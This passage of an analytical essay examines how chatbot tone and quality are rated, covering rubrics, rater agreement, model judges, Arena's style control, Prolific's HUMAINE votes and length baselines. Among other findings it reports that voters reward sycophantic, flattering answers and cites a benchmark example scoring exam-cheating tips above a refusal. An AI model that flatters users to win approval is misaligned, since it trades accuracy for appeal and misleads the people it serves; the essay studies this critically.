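All four examples contain the same facts, so raters won't conclude that accuracy matters here. Badly chosen examples can undermine a good description. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test of how likeable chatbots are, illustrates its scores for matching a user's formality with replies to someone who has just watched a comedy and writes "lmao". The description of the lowest score, 1, mentions being stiff with a casual user, but the stiffest reply, which gives the film's year and director, is the example for a 2. The example for a 1 is a friendly remark and a question about the best scene, hardly different from the example for a 3.

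Next, five people independently score the same thirty replies. Suppose they agree on the 0s and 3s but disagree about expressions of sympathy, and about explanations to customers whose messages don't show what they already know. The developer could then add a rule that sympathy scores 0 unless it casts doubt on the customer's ability, and another that one sentence of explanation scores 0 when the message doesn't show what the customer knows. If the raters also disagree about a long, respectful reply with one insulting line, the developer could add a third rule that a reply gets the score of its worst sentence.

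The second trial needs new replies, because the raters will remember what they decided about the old ones. It should also include some deliberately altered replies. Adding "Well done for sending the right form!" to a good reply should raise its condescension score, but changing the correct £12 to a wrong amount should not.

### How much revision helps

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues at Meta (2025) used a similar process on a large scale in *MENLO* to measure whether replies in 47 language varieties read as if a native speaker had written them. They divided this quality into fluency, tone, localised tone (fit with local manners and expressions) and localised factuality (accurate, complete information about local matters). At least three native speakers graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the dataset has 6,423 pairs of replies.

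The first attempt covered localised tone in five languages that the researchers spoke, and they could not agree reliably on the ratings. They then rewrote the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete, built a new rating tool and screened the annotators. Between the pilot and the final dataset, the share of paired ratings within one point of each other rose from 70% to 77% for tone and from 75% to 82% for localised tone, and stayed at 78% for localised factuality.

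These gains are modest, and agreement within one point is a lenient standard, since two people picking grades at random would meet it 52% of the time. The improvements were also introduced together, so nobody can say how much the guidelines contributed. For Italian, agreement on localised tone fell from 79% to 71%.

Whitehouse and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for tone, which is very high for a subjective quality and hard to square with the 77%. The tone ratings had a standard deviation of 1.35, so two unrelated ratings would have an average squared difference of about 3.6 (2 × 1.35²). If 23% of paired ratings were at least two points apart, the observed average was at least 0.92 (0.23 × 4). Alpha, in its usual form for numerical scales, could then be at most

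1 − 0.92 / 3.6 ≈ 0.75

The two figures probably describe different sets of ratings, and the lower one is the safer guide to what a developer can expect.

### Criteria that absorb other qualities

Even perfect agreement would not show that the raters were judging tone. MENLO divides tone into being helpful, insightful, engaging and fair, and has a rubric for each. The rubric for insight lists incomplete or inaccurate answers as grounds for a 1. Its description of a 4 includes complete and accurate information and the use of special tools where relevant, such as a plugin for Reels, Meta's short videos. A warm letter with the wrong date for the last bill could therefore get a low score for tone, and a developer who saw only the score might rewrite the greeting instead of correcting the date. Such a rubric can also increase agreement, because two raters who disagree about warmth may both notice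 that the answer is wrong.

One of MENLO's examples for a fair tone uses a Danish prompt asking how to read tiny notes on one's wrist during an exam. A reply that declined to help and added that honest effort is always better got a 2, while a reply with tips on where to put the notes and how to practise reading them got a 4. The 2 might be for preaching, which the guidelines discourage, or for refusing. Raters can't use a single grade to judge both whether a chatbot should help someone cheat and how it should sound when it declines.

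MENLO also scores some condescension under localised factuality rather than tone. A response can earn a 1 on that dimension for explaining basic local knowledge to local people, and avoiding patronising explanations is part of the criteria for a 4. A developer who checked only the tone scores for condescension would miss these cases.

LikeBench divides likability into seven dimensions: emotional adaptation, formality matching, knowledge adaptation, understanding references, length, humour, and bringing up personal details from earlier conversations. These dimensions overlap, because the rubrics for at least four of them mark down generic replies, so a model that personalises its replies gets credit for it several times. Of the five models that Rahman and colleagues tested, GPT-5 came first on six dimensions and Qwen3 came last on all seven. Either general ability or this double counting could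 explain the pattern.

A developer can check whether criteria overlap by testing how well the scores on one predict the scores on another. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) does this with expert ratings of conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. One set of nine questions asked, among other things, whether a reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted and seen. For eight of the nine, the answers to the other questions accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The experts hardly distinguished between these words despite their different meanings, so two or three questions would have given the researchers nearly as much information.

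### Model judges with and without a rubric

Whitehouse and colleagues had eight models grade replies on all four dimensions, with and without the rubrics. The models graded either one reply at a time or both replies to a prompt together. The table gives the average results. The first column is macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a judge matches the human grades, counting each of the five grades equally. The second column is how often the judge's grades ordered or tied the two replies as the human grades did.

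| | Matching the grade | Matching the order |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, no rubric | 22.3 | 39.1% |
| One reply, with rubric | 26.5 | 41.5% |
| Two replies, no rubric | 35.2 | 55.8% |
| Two replies, with rubric | 35.9 | 56.8% |

Seeing a second reply helped the judge much more than having the rubric did. Part of the improvement in the second column may come from ties, since a judge that grades replies separately will often give both a 4 where people saw a difference. But the grades also became more accurate, so ties can't explain all of the improvement. A second reply evidently gives the judge something to measure against, as a rubric does, and a judge that already has one gains little from the other.

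The rubrics still matter when two replies are compared, because they define what a score of 3 means and therefore whether the better reply is good enough to send. When replies were scored singly, the rubrics' effect varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 gained ten points on the first measure, while o3 gained only one.

Further training on human grades raised the best judge's agreement with the human ranking to 62.6%. Whitehouse and colleagues then used another trained judge to improve a small model's writing in ten languages. Human graders scored the new replies 0.36 points higher on average, while the closest model judge put the gain at 0.86. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the judges reward a caricature of native style.

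A few human ratings can correct some errors of this kind. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula that converts a judge's scores into predictions of human ratings. With 20 to 320 human labels, the converted scores matched people better than the raw ones. But the formula can only correct errors that show up in the labelled replies, so a developer whose model changes its style will need new labels.

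Kumar and colleagues tested judges on empathy, which is closer to condescension. Three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and three models answered 21 questions about 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that Google has since replaced. The agreement figures are weighted kappas, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. These are the results for the six questions that the researchers wrote themselves:

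| How far the supporter... | Experts with each other | Model with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| turned the focus to themselves | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| gave unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| validated the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| showed understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
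| dismissed the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Across all 21 questions, the median was 0.58 for the experts with each other, 0.60 for the model and 0.33 for the crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models approach expert reliability. The comparison flatters the model a little, because the first column compares single experts, while the second compares the model with the median of all three, which is steadier than any one of them. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a fourth expert as good as the others would match the panel at about

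0.58 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.58) ≈ 0.68

The model was therefore somewhat worse than another expert would have been, though much better than the crowdworkers.

The model did best on questions about things that are visible in a reply, such as a question or a piece of advice. It did worst on dismissal, the closest of the six questions to condescension. By the same formula, a fourth expert would have reached about 0.60 on dismissal. With only 50 conversations, a few odd ratings could have lowered the model's figure a good deal, but the gap between it and the expert's figure is too large to ignore. The dismissal question also gave about as little detail as the first draft of the condescension question, so describing each rating level might help.

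Dismissal is hard to spot. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", and the experts called this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed. The others thought the remark validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, and showed understanding. Condescending remarks often sound friendly too, so a criterion needs examples of kind-sounding replies that fail it.

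### Rubrics and overall impressions

A developer could also skip the criteria and ask people which of two replies is better. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, did this for feedback on things like a presentation or a song. In each scenario, the speaker privately rates the performance from 0 to 3 hearts. The speaker's goal is to be informative, to make the performer feel good, or both; some scenarios state no goal. People recruited online and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote what the speaker would say.

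The 156 evaluators preferred the model's reply over the person's in 66% of trials. The share ranged from 58% when there was no stated goal to 72% when the goal was to be informative.

Linguists distinguish positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and interest, from negative politeness, which avoids imposing on people through hedges and indirectness. People used less negative politeness as the performance got better, but the models kept hedging even when their replies contained only praise. Zhao and Hawkins warn that listeners may hear hedged praise as faint praise, though they didn't test how listeners interpreted it.

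This difference doesn't explain the evaluators' choices. Preferred and rejected replies used about the same mix of strategies. A program that compared the texts' wording and meaning distinguished human replies from model replies 83% of the time, but preferred replies from rejected ones only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that evaluators may have overlooked the goal and the hearts and picked whatever sounded nicer. That can't be the whole explanation, because evaluators also preferred replies written for the stated goal over those written for a different one, by 66% to 34% for human replies and 75% to 25% for model replies. Another possibility is that the people who wrote the replies didn't try very hard.

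An overall choice can reflect qualities that nobody has managed to put into a criterion, which is its great advantage. But those qualities may be undesirable, such as the flattery that public votes tend to reward. A rubric misses qualities outside its criteria, but it shows which criteria a model does poorly on. In LikeBench, GPT-5 had the highest average, 3.94 out of 5, but came fourth of five on length because its replies were often longer than the user wanted. The average alone would have hidden this problem, which a developer can act on.

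Rubrics are therefore better for finding and fixing a known fault, and overall choices are better for checking that the fixes improved the replies. It makes sense to collect both, with the overall choice first so that the criteria don't influence it. If a reply scores well on every criterion but keeps losing comparisons, the rubric is probably missing something, and the raters' reasons for their choices may suggest a criterion to add.

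### When the same tone suits one reader and not another

Suppose the customer had written, "I don't know what probate is, and I don't understand this bill." The reply that explained what an unpaid balance means would deserve a 0 for condescension instead of a 1, and the reply that left out the explanation would be less helpful. Sometimes raters need to know more about the customer than the message shows.

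LikeBench judges replies by how well they suit a particular user. Each of its 50 imaginary users has a detailed personality and conversational style. One may want formal language at work and relaxed language elsewhere, and another may want blunt answers only on request. On knowledge adaptation, the top score requires a reply that is "neither condescending nor overwhelming" for that user. In the example, a PhD student asks why the sky is blue instead of violet. The best reply includes the mathematical relation between wavelength and scattering, while a reply about blue light bouncing around more gets a 2. The scores would probably be reversed if the user were ten years old.

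However, no real users took part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the profiles, played the users and scored the replies. Rahman and colleagues checked the scores by reading conversations from five of the 50 profiles, and report strong alignment with human judgement but give no agreement figure. They also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes broke character partway through a test when it was the chatbot being tested. LikeBench therefore measures how well a model's replies suit formal or blunt users as Claude simulates them, and real users of those kinds may have different preferences.

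The right tone also depends on the occasion. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a human-resources officer who has to write awkward emails, such as one refusing a new employee a private office. The researchers reduced tone to formality and empathy, where empathy is how much an email tries to understand and help the recipient. Gemini 3 Flash scored each paragraph of more than 600 emails from 1 to 7 on both, and the researchers averaged the scores for each email. They report that the scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

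The models' emails were nearly all high in both empathy and formality. People's emails varied much more, and some were curt and casual. When models rewrote the human emails, the empathy and formality scores generally rose, and the emails furthest from the models' usual style changed most. A small Qwen model couldn't turn model-written emails into curt, casual ones until it was given human examples. If a company lets a model polish all its letters, they will probably sound more alike.

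Two scores make this shift easy to see, but we can't tell from them whether it is an improvement. A condescending email may well score high on empathy because it is full of concern for the recipient. Averaging over paragraphs also hides isolated lapses. For example, three paragraphs that score 7 and one that scores 1 average 5.5, although the recipient may remember only the low-scoring paragraph.

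Nguyen and colleagues also wrote a separate tact rubric for each scenario, which show why more empathy isn't always better. In one scenario, a company may rehire a sacked engineer if he recognises what he did wrong. A very soft or empathetic tone loses marks there because it plays down the seriousness of his mistakes. In another, two colleagues are fighting over a late project, and an overly enthusiastic email counts as condescending. But rewriting the emails to the engineer did not generally make them less tactful. The human emails averaged 2.50 for tact, and the rewritten ones averaged between 3.22 and 3.59 with three of the four models and 2.45 with the other. The rewriting may have fixed other faults that outweighed any extra softness, which an empathy score alone could not reveal.

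Outside raters can misjudge tone even when they know the reader and the occasion. For six of the questions in the study by Kumar and colleagues, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. Their ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' (a median kappa of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues point out that the askers and the crowdworkers may both simply have been generous, which would raise their weighted kappa. But the experts' figure is still low enough to be a concern for anyone who wants to know how a reply feels to the person who gets it. The phone company can ask some of its customers whether a reply talked down to them, then check whether its raters mark the same replies as condescending.

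## Reading taste from crowd votes

The phone company can survey a few hundred of its own customers, while public comparison sites have collected millions of votes from anyone who visits. Those votes reflect taste, but also influences such as length, layout and flattery. Researchers have tried to correct for these influences and to estimate how often they decide a vote.

### From votes to a ranking

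The best-known site is Arena. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and later became a company called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad". The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

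Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes, estimating one strength for each model. It then multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, which doesn't change the predictions. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a public score, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena gives votes on common matchups less weight than votes on rare ones.

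Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes which votes the company throws out. Arena removes surplus copies of very common prompts, which account for about 10% of all votes, and conversations in which someone tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. Since September 2025, it has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically odd.

Developers can test several unreleased versions of a model under code names before choosing one to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises this practice, and argues that unequal access to Arena's data lets some developers overfit, that is, tune their models to win on this particular site. Arena replied that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points when there are 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. This is a good answer to the worry that developers can publish a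 version that scored well by luck, but it doesn't address overfitting, because a model tuned to Arena voters' preferences will continue to please them.

### Subtracting style

In 2024 the site's researchers wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a method called style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes

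log(odds that A beats B) = (a − b) + g × d

where a and b are the two models' strengths, d is the difference in length between their answers, and g is how much length counts. The difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that its effect can be compared with those of other features. Dividing by the total means that 20 extra words matter a great deal between answers of 20 and 40 words and hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520. Headings, bold text and lists each get a term of their own.

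The software estimates all these numbers together. Because a and b account for how often each model usually wins, g depends mainly on whether a model does better than usual when its answer is unusually long for that matchup.

LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for any formatting feature. If LMSYS rescaled the length difference to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer won about 56% of the time between equally strong models. Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, and A's answers are typically longer by that amount. A's lead in log-odds is 0.20, but length alone would give it 0.25. A's strength is therefore about 0.05 below B's, and the formula predicts that A would win only 49% of votes if the answers were equally long.

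Corrections of this size changed some models' ranks considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The method can also subtract too much. LMSYS acknowledges that length may go together with quality, for example when an answer to a hard question shows its reasoning. A letter that tells the bereaved customer how to get a refund is longer than one that doesn't, and it deserves to win, but the formula adjusts for its extra length just as it would for padding. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials that deliberately varied the length of answers, which would separate the effects of length and quality much better than any analysis of existing votes.

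### Corrections that Arena has added since

Style control was the default view of Arena's text ranking in late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking from the data company Scale AI that also corrects for length and formatting, as well as for how long an answer takes to load. In August 2025, Arena stopped correcting for style when ranking models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

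Arena later extended the method to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the models' side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Correcting for tone and emoji lowered the rank of Grok 3 and raised that of Claude 3.7. But some of these voters may have needed warmth, so this correction has the same weakness as the one for length.

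Arena made two more corrections in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the chat came from the same developer's model. Arena added a term to the formula for each effect.

Adding terms works only for influences that somebody has noticed and can measure. Anything else that wins votes, such as a confident manner, still counts as strength. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has also ranked models since July 2026 with reward models built on its users' preferences. Any bias left in the votes could carry over into those automatic scores.

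### Asking a paid cross-section of the public

Arena's voters choose to visit the site, and many of them bring programming problems. Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, runs a ranking called HUMAINE with a more representative group. In the design described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), participants in the UK and US earn £9 an hour. Each participant chooses a topic and sends at least three messages, each of which goes to two unnamed models at once. The participant then picks the better model, or a tie, on task performance, communication style, trust and how smoothly the conversation went, and finally picks an overall winner.

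Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 23,707 people, 51 models and 50,769 votes with an overall winner, up to June 2026. To predict those winners from the conversations, Prolific trained predictors on measures of length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from language models. These predictors were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 59% for predictors that used only a numerical summary of the text's meaning.

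Three attempts to improve accuracy failed. A model judge that read both conversations, sometimes with the participant's earlier explanations as a guide, changed accuracy by about a point. Sorting people into hidden groups with different preferences did not help. Prolific also had a language model explain votes whose outcome it knew, turned the explanations into new features (such as whether an answer commits to a recommendation), and scored the conversations on them without revealing which had won. These features lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The explanations were rationalisations, though they had sounded convincing, and a model's explanations of why readers preferred a letter are likely to be rationalisations too.

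Most of the misses were on close contests. Prolific does not call the remaining 34% noise, because nobody has yet judged the same conversations twice. If people's inconsistency were the only limit on prediction, they would repeat their own choices between 55% and 66% of the time in a retest. The lower figure assumes that every vote is equally uncertain (0.66² + 0.34²), and the higher one assumes that about a third of the votes are certain and the rest are coin tosses. A result above 66% would prove that the votes contain something predictable that the predictors missed.

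The 66% has no human benchmark either. Participants judge their own conversations, so no two people judge the same pair of answers, and human agreement can't be measured in the usual way. Prolific says that people mostly agree on which answer is stronger when they pick a winner, but the design can't test that directly.

### One impression behind five ratings

The four detailed ratings add only limited information. Prolific found that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in the five responses, which suggests that people form one overall impression and then express it several times. In an earlier pilot by Petrova and colleagues, 514 people rated models on 30 qualities and barely distinguished how well a model did the task from how well it reasoned. Similarly, the experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues barely distinguished feeling validated from feeling accepted.

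This 65% is very likely close to the 66% limit on prediction by coincidence, though Prolific thinks it probably isn't. The 65% is a share of variation and the 66% is a rate of correct guesses, so one doesn't cap the other. A predictor that fully recovered a person's overall impression would get the overall winner right nearly every time.

The ratings do reveal how people reach a decision. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes into three families:

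| Family | Share of votes | Pattern of the detailed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | about 42% | All favour the overall winner, with at most one tie |
| Focus | about 41% | Some favour the winner and the rest are ties |
| Flip | about 17% | At least one favours the loser |

In a flip, a voter might choose the friendlier answer while admitting that the other one did more. Voters who flipped were also slightly less keen to use the winner again (4.27 out of 5, against 4.52 after a sweep), but an ordinary ranking counts flips and sweeps equally.

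The 9,681 people with at least two comparisons repeated the same detailed pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Prolific treats this as partly a personal trait. Some of it may come from how people fill in forms, since a hurried participant who clicks the same side five times will produce a sweep every time. Prolific also points out that the patterns come from the ratings, so they describe a judgement already made and can't be used to predict it.

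### Why demographics matter little and still move rankings

According to Prolific, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure is based partly on how much people wrote in optional comments, which is a weak stand-in for judgement. But the link between demographic group and the three families is also very weak, with a Cramér's V of about 0.05, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

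Yet rankings differ between groups. In Petrova and colleagues' earlier data, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. In the June 2026 data, DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, and the reverse was true of the Claude Opus models.

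Both findings can be true. Suppose 52% of young voters and 48% of older voters prefer model A to model B. Knowing someone's age lets you guess their vote correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and age explains less than 0.2% of the variation in votes. But A ranks above B among young voters and below it among older ones. When many models are this close, such small differences can move a model several places in the ranking.

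The phone company should therefore make sure its raters aren't all young, because young raters alone could produce a different average. Prolific plans to give participants psychological questionnaires and test whether the answers predict people's judgments better than demographics do. The target is modest, because demographics have an association of only about 0.1 with those judgments.

### Wins on substance and wins on surface

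Prolific also asked what kind of answer wins. Language models scored each conversation on features that participants had not rated directly, including "substance", which is how far the answer did what the person wanted. Prolific calls it a "taste win" when the answer with more substance wins without being longer or more flattering. A "cheap win" is when an answer with less substance wins and is longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1 (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 2.60).

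This ratio leaves out most of the votes. For two independent counts T and C, the standard error of the logarithm of T/C is about √(1/T + 1/C), so an interval this wide implies roughly 7,600 taste wins and 3,000 cheap wins. Together these make up about a fifth of the 49,383 votes in the analysis, and in the rest the winner fits neither description.

It is also unclear what ratio of taste wins to cheap wins random voting would give. When two answers tie on length and flattery, a win for the more effective one seems to count as a taste win, but a win for the other can't count as a cheap win because it had no surface advantage. For example, 100 pairs might each have a more effective answer, with the two answers tied on length and flattery in 60 pairs and the less effective one longer or more flattering in the other 40. Coin tosses would then produce about 50 taste wins and 20 cheap wins, a ratio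 of 2.5 to 1.

Those numbers are invented, but ties do seem to be common. Only about 15% of winners were wordier than the answer they beat, yet wordier answers lost only slightly more often than they won, so about two thirds of the pairs must have tied on wordiness. Prolific could settle the matter by shuffling the votes at random and publishing the resulting ratio.

The odds ratios are better evidence, because an odds ratio of 1 always means no effect. Here, each one shows how an answer's odds of winning change when it scores a standard deviation higher than the other answer on a feature. The win rates assume that the answers are otherwise evenly matched.

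| Feature | All votes: odds ratio | Win rate | Allowing for model strength: odds ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 60% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 57% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 48% | 0.96 | 49% |

The last two columns adjust for each model's Bradley-Terry strength, as style control does. Without this adjustment, a feature's estimated effect includes the effects of everything else that distinguishes the models that have it. The adjustment reduces the advantage of a more flattering answer from seven points above an even chance to three, and the advantage of a more effective one from ten to six. Both effects are small, but people respond about twice as strongly to substance as to flattery.

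Allowing for model strength reduces the raw effect of sycophancy by about 60%, as one would expect if the more successful models were on average the more flattering. Prolific attributes the reduction to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but that would have the opposite result. Flattering answers would often lose because of their other faults, so allowing for strength would make the effect of flattery larger. Noise in the scores could also shrink the effect, since comparisons within a matchup depend on finer differences. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that the models that lean on flattery are already near the bottom.

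### Whether the crowd has taste

Prolific concludes that the crowd has more taste than people in the field assume. The votes support a weaker claim, that people tend to choose answers that a language model rates as more effective. Whether this amounts to taste depends on how good the model's judgement is. If the model and the voters both favour answers that sound confident, they will agree for a bad reason, and their agreement will be easy to mistake for taste.

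The scoring of substance is also crude. In the analysis by Petrova and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored goal achievement 4 or 5 out of 5 in 92.6% of conversations. The instructions reserved a 5 for a model that offered something useful beyond the request. If the later scores followed the same pattern, the answer rated more effective was often just the one that added more beyond the request, which could be a fault in a letter to a grieving customer.

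Some of Prolific's own results give reason to doubt the crowd's taste. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, earned top marks for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half of the ranking. Participants seem to have found them clinical. Answers that expressed the right amount of doubt won slightly less often than overconfident ones (an odds ratio of 0.91, or a win rate of about 48%). A judge with good taste in advice would presumably prefer the answers with the right amount of doubt.

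Prolific also built a "taste board", which ranks models after subtracting the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. It correlates with the ordinary ranking at 0.99, which may mean that surface appeal hardly affects the order of the models, though Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 5th to 10th and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 9th to 6th. The high correlation is not independent evidence that the voters were right, because the board starts from the same votes and removes only three influences.

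An independent check would need judges from outside the crowd, because experts can reach the opposite verdict. Trained writers did so in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. HUMAINE has no panel of doctors, cooks or editors judging the same conversations.

Prolific has a commercial interest in the conclusion that ordinary people have taste and that understanding them takes more than demographics. It sells human data to AI developers and advertises "Behaviour, Taste and Judgement" as something they can buy. But it also published the failed predictions and the reward for flattery, which help its business less.

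Prolific's report also sensibly warns that the taste board is experimental, that its shifts show direction more than exact size, and that the surface scores are stand-ins produced by language models. It advises developers not to train on HUMAINE's results, because length and flattery are the easiest parts of a preference score to raise. Rankings can also hide a drift toward flattery if all the models become more flattering together.

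Surface appeal may already matter more than it did. The gap between wins on taste and wins on surface appeal narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026, while the share of contests decided on surface rose from 6.6% towards 9%. If that share counts the same surface wins, the ratio of taste wins to surface wins has fallen from about 2.5 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. Prolific found no sign that newer models flatter more. It explains the change by saying that more models are now equally good, so smaller differences decide the vote.

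### Whether longer answers win

Prolific's finding that longer answers don't win contradicts a good deal of earlier evidence, including the 2024 result from Arena. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that the developers of AlpacaEval, an automatic test, did not correct for length at first because people had shown a similar bias toward longer answers. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

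Liu (2026) compared eleven surface features in about 98,000 Arena votes from 2025 and found that word count was the strongest predictor of the winner. Its coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the two models were about equally strong, so part of the apparent preference for long answers was a preference for better models, which also wrote more. Model strength can't explain all of it, because LMSYS had already controlled for it in 2024 and still found an effect of length, with an odds ratio of about 1.28.

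A more likely reason is that the two projects measured different things. LMSYS counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces. Prolific used a language model's score for verbosity, which means using more words than needed. A long answer full of useful detail could score low for verbosity and high for substance. Prolific says that long answers win when they are long because they are complete. Participants praised some models for being thorough but also complained about their "walls of text". People may therefore prefer longer answers on average while disliking padding, in which case the two results don't conflict.

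The voters and their tasks differ as well. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 26% of recent prompts involved coding and fewer than a fifth came from multi-turn conversations. Petrova and colleagues classified 71.5% of HUMAINE conversations as requests for information, and every conversation had at least three turns. Someone reading a third long answer may have less patience for length than a visitor who votes after one answer.

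LMArena found the effects of style fairly stable over time in data up to July 2025, so if tastes have changed now that nearly every model writes at length, the change would have to be more recent.

The difference in measurement is the easiest of these explanations to test. LMArena has released 140,000 conversations with their votes, so anyone could have a language model score them for verbosity and see whether the preference for length disappears. Prolific keeps its recent conversations private to stop developers from training on them, but it could count the words itself and fit Arena's formula to the result.

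## Ruling out shortcuts with simple baselines

Suppose the phone company has 100 pairs of condolence letters, and its editors have marked the better letter in each. A model judge picks the same letter as the editors in 75 pairs, which looks well above guessing. But if the better letter is also the longer one in 70 of the pairs, a rule that always picks the longer letter scores 70 with no taste at all. To find out whether a judge does more than follow length, the company has to split the pairs:

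| | Pairs | Judge A right | Judge B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better letter is longer | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Better letter is shorter | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 75 |

Judge A is right on only 27% of the pairs in which the better letter is shorter, which is worse than guessing, so it mostly judges by length. Judge B is about equally accurate whether the better letter is shorter or longer, so length can't explain its score.

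A simple baseline is a rule that uses only surface cues, such as "pick the longer letter". A developer should try several before interpreting a judge's accuracy, and should change the test if any of them does well.

| Rule with no taste | Design change that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Pick the first item | Put the better item first in half of the pairs, and show every pair in both orders |
| Pick the longer text | Include as many pairs in which the better text is shorter, or match the texts for correctness and length |
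| Pick the text with fewer stock phrases | Include good texts with a few stock phrases and dull texts with none |
| Pick the work by the better-known author | Remove the names, and pair works by the same author |
| Pick by filename or leftover formatting | Rename the files and format all the texts alike |
| Pick the more sensible-sounding option without seeing the task | Hide the task from several judges, and drop the pairs they still get right |
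| Pick the more fashionable topic | Pair works on the same topic from the same date |

### Cues in the text

In the legal test by Yang and colleagues, the answer they had designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so choosing the longer answer would have identified it almost every time. The lawyers identified it only 66.9% of the time.

After Yang and colleagues had made the weaker answers the longer ones, twelve of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. They had preferred the better answer 70.3% of the time, and now did so 43.7% of the time. If Q is the advantage of quality in percentage points and L the advantage of length, then

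50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. With answers of equal length, the lawyers would have chosen the better one about 57% of the time. The 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2, so quality may have mattered very little or almost as much as length. The calculation also assumes that the rewriting changed nothing except length.

Length isn't always the best cue. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 60 pairs of stories, each with one story from a model that reasons before it writes and one from a model that doesn't. Readers favoured the reasoning model more when its sentences were shorter than the other model's (a correlation of −0.59). Nearly all of this correlation came from the GPT models, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of about the same length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113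 votes from a French comparison site and finds no significant effect of sentence length. Bold type and a varied vocabulary were associated with winning, though the estimated effect of bold fell by almost half after the researchers controlled for length and language.

The useful cues vary with the material, so a developer can let software find the best combination. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a baseline trained on 13 surface features of summaries. Some were ordinary, such as sentence length, while others picked up quirks of the systems that had produced the summaries, such as missing capitals and stray spaces before punctuation. Predictors that read the judge models' internal activity agreed with experts better than this baseline did, so they had found something that the 13 features missed.

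A count of stock phrases is a good baseline but a poor measure of taste. *SlopBench* (2026) scores 19,928 texts from 18 models for repeated openings, stock constructions, paragraph rhythm and length. Its ranking of the models changes with the kind of writing and the weight given to each measure. It does not measure truth, coherence or usefulness, so a letter that gives the wrong date for the last bill could get an excellent score.

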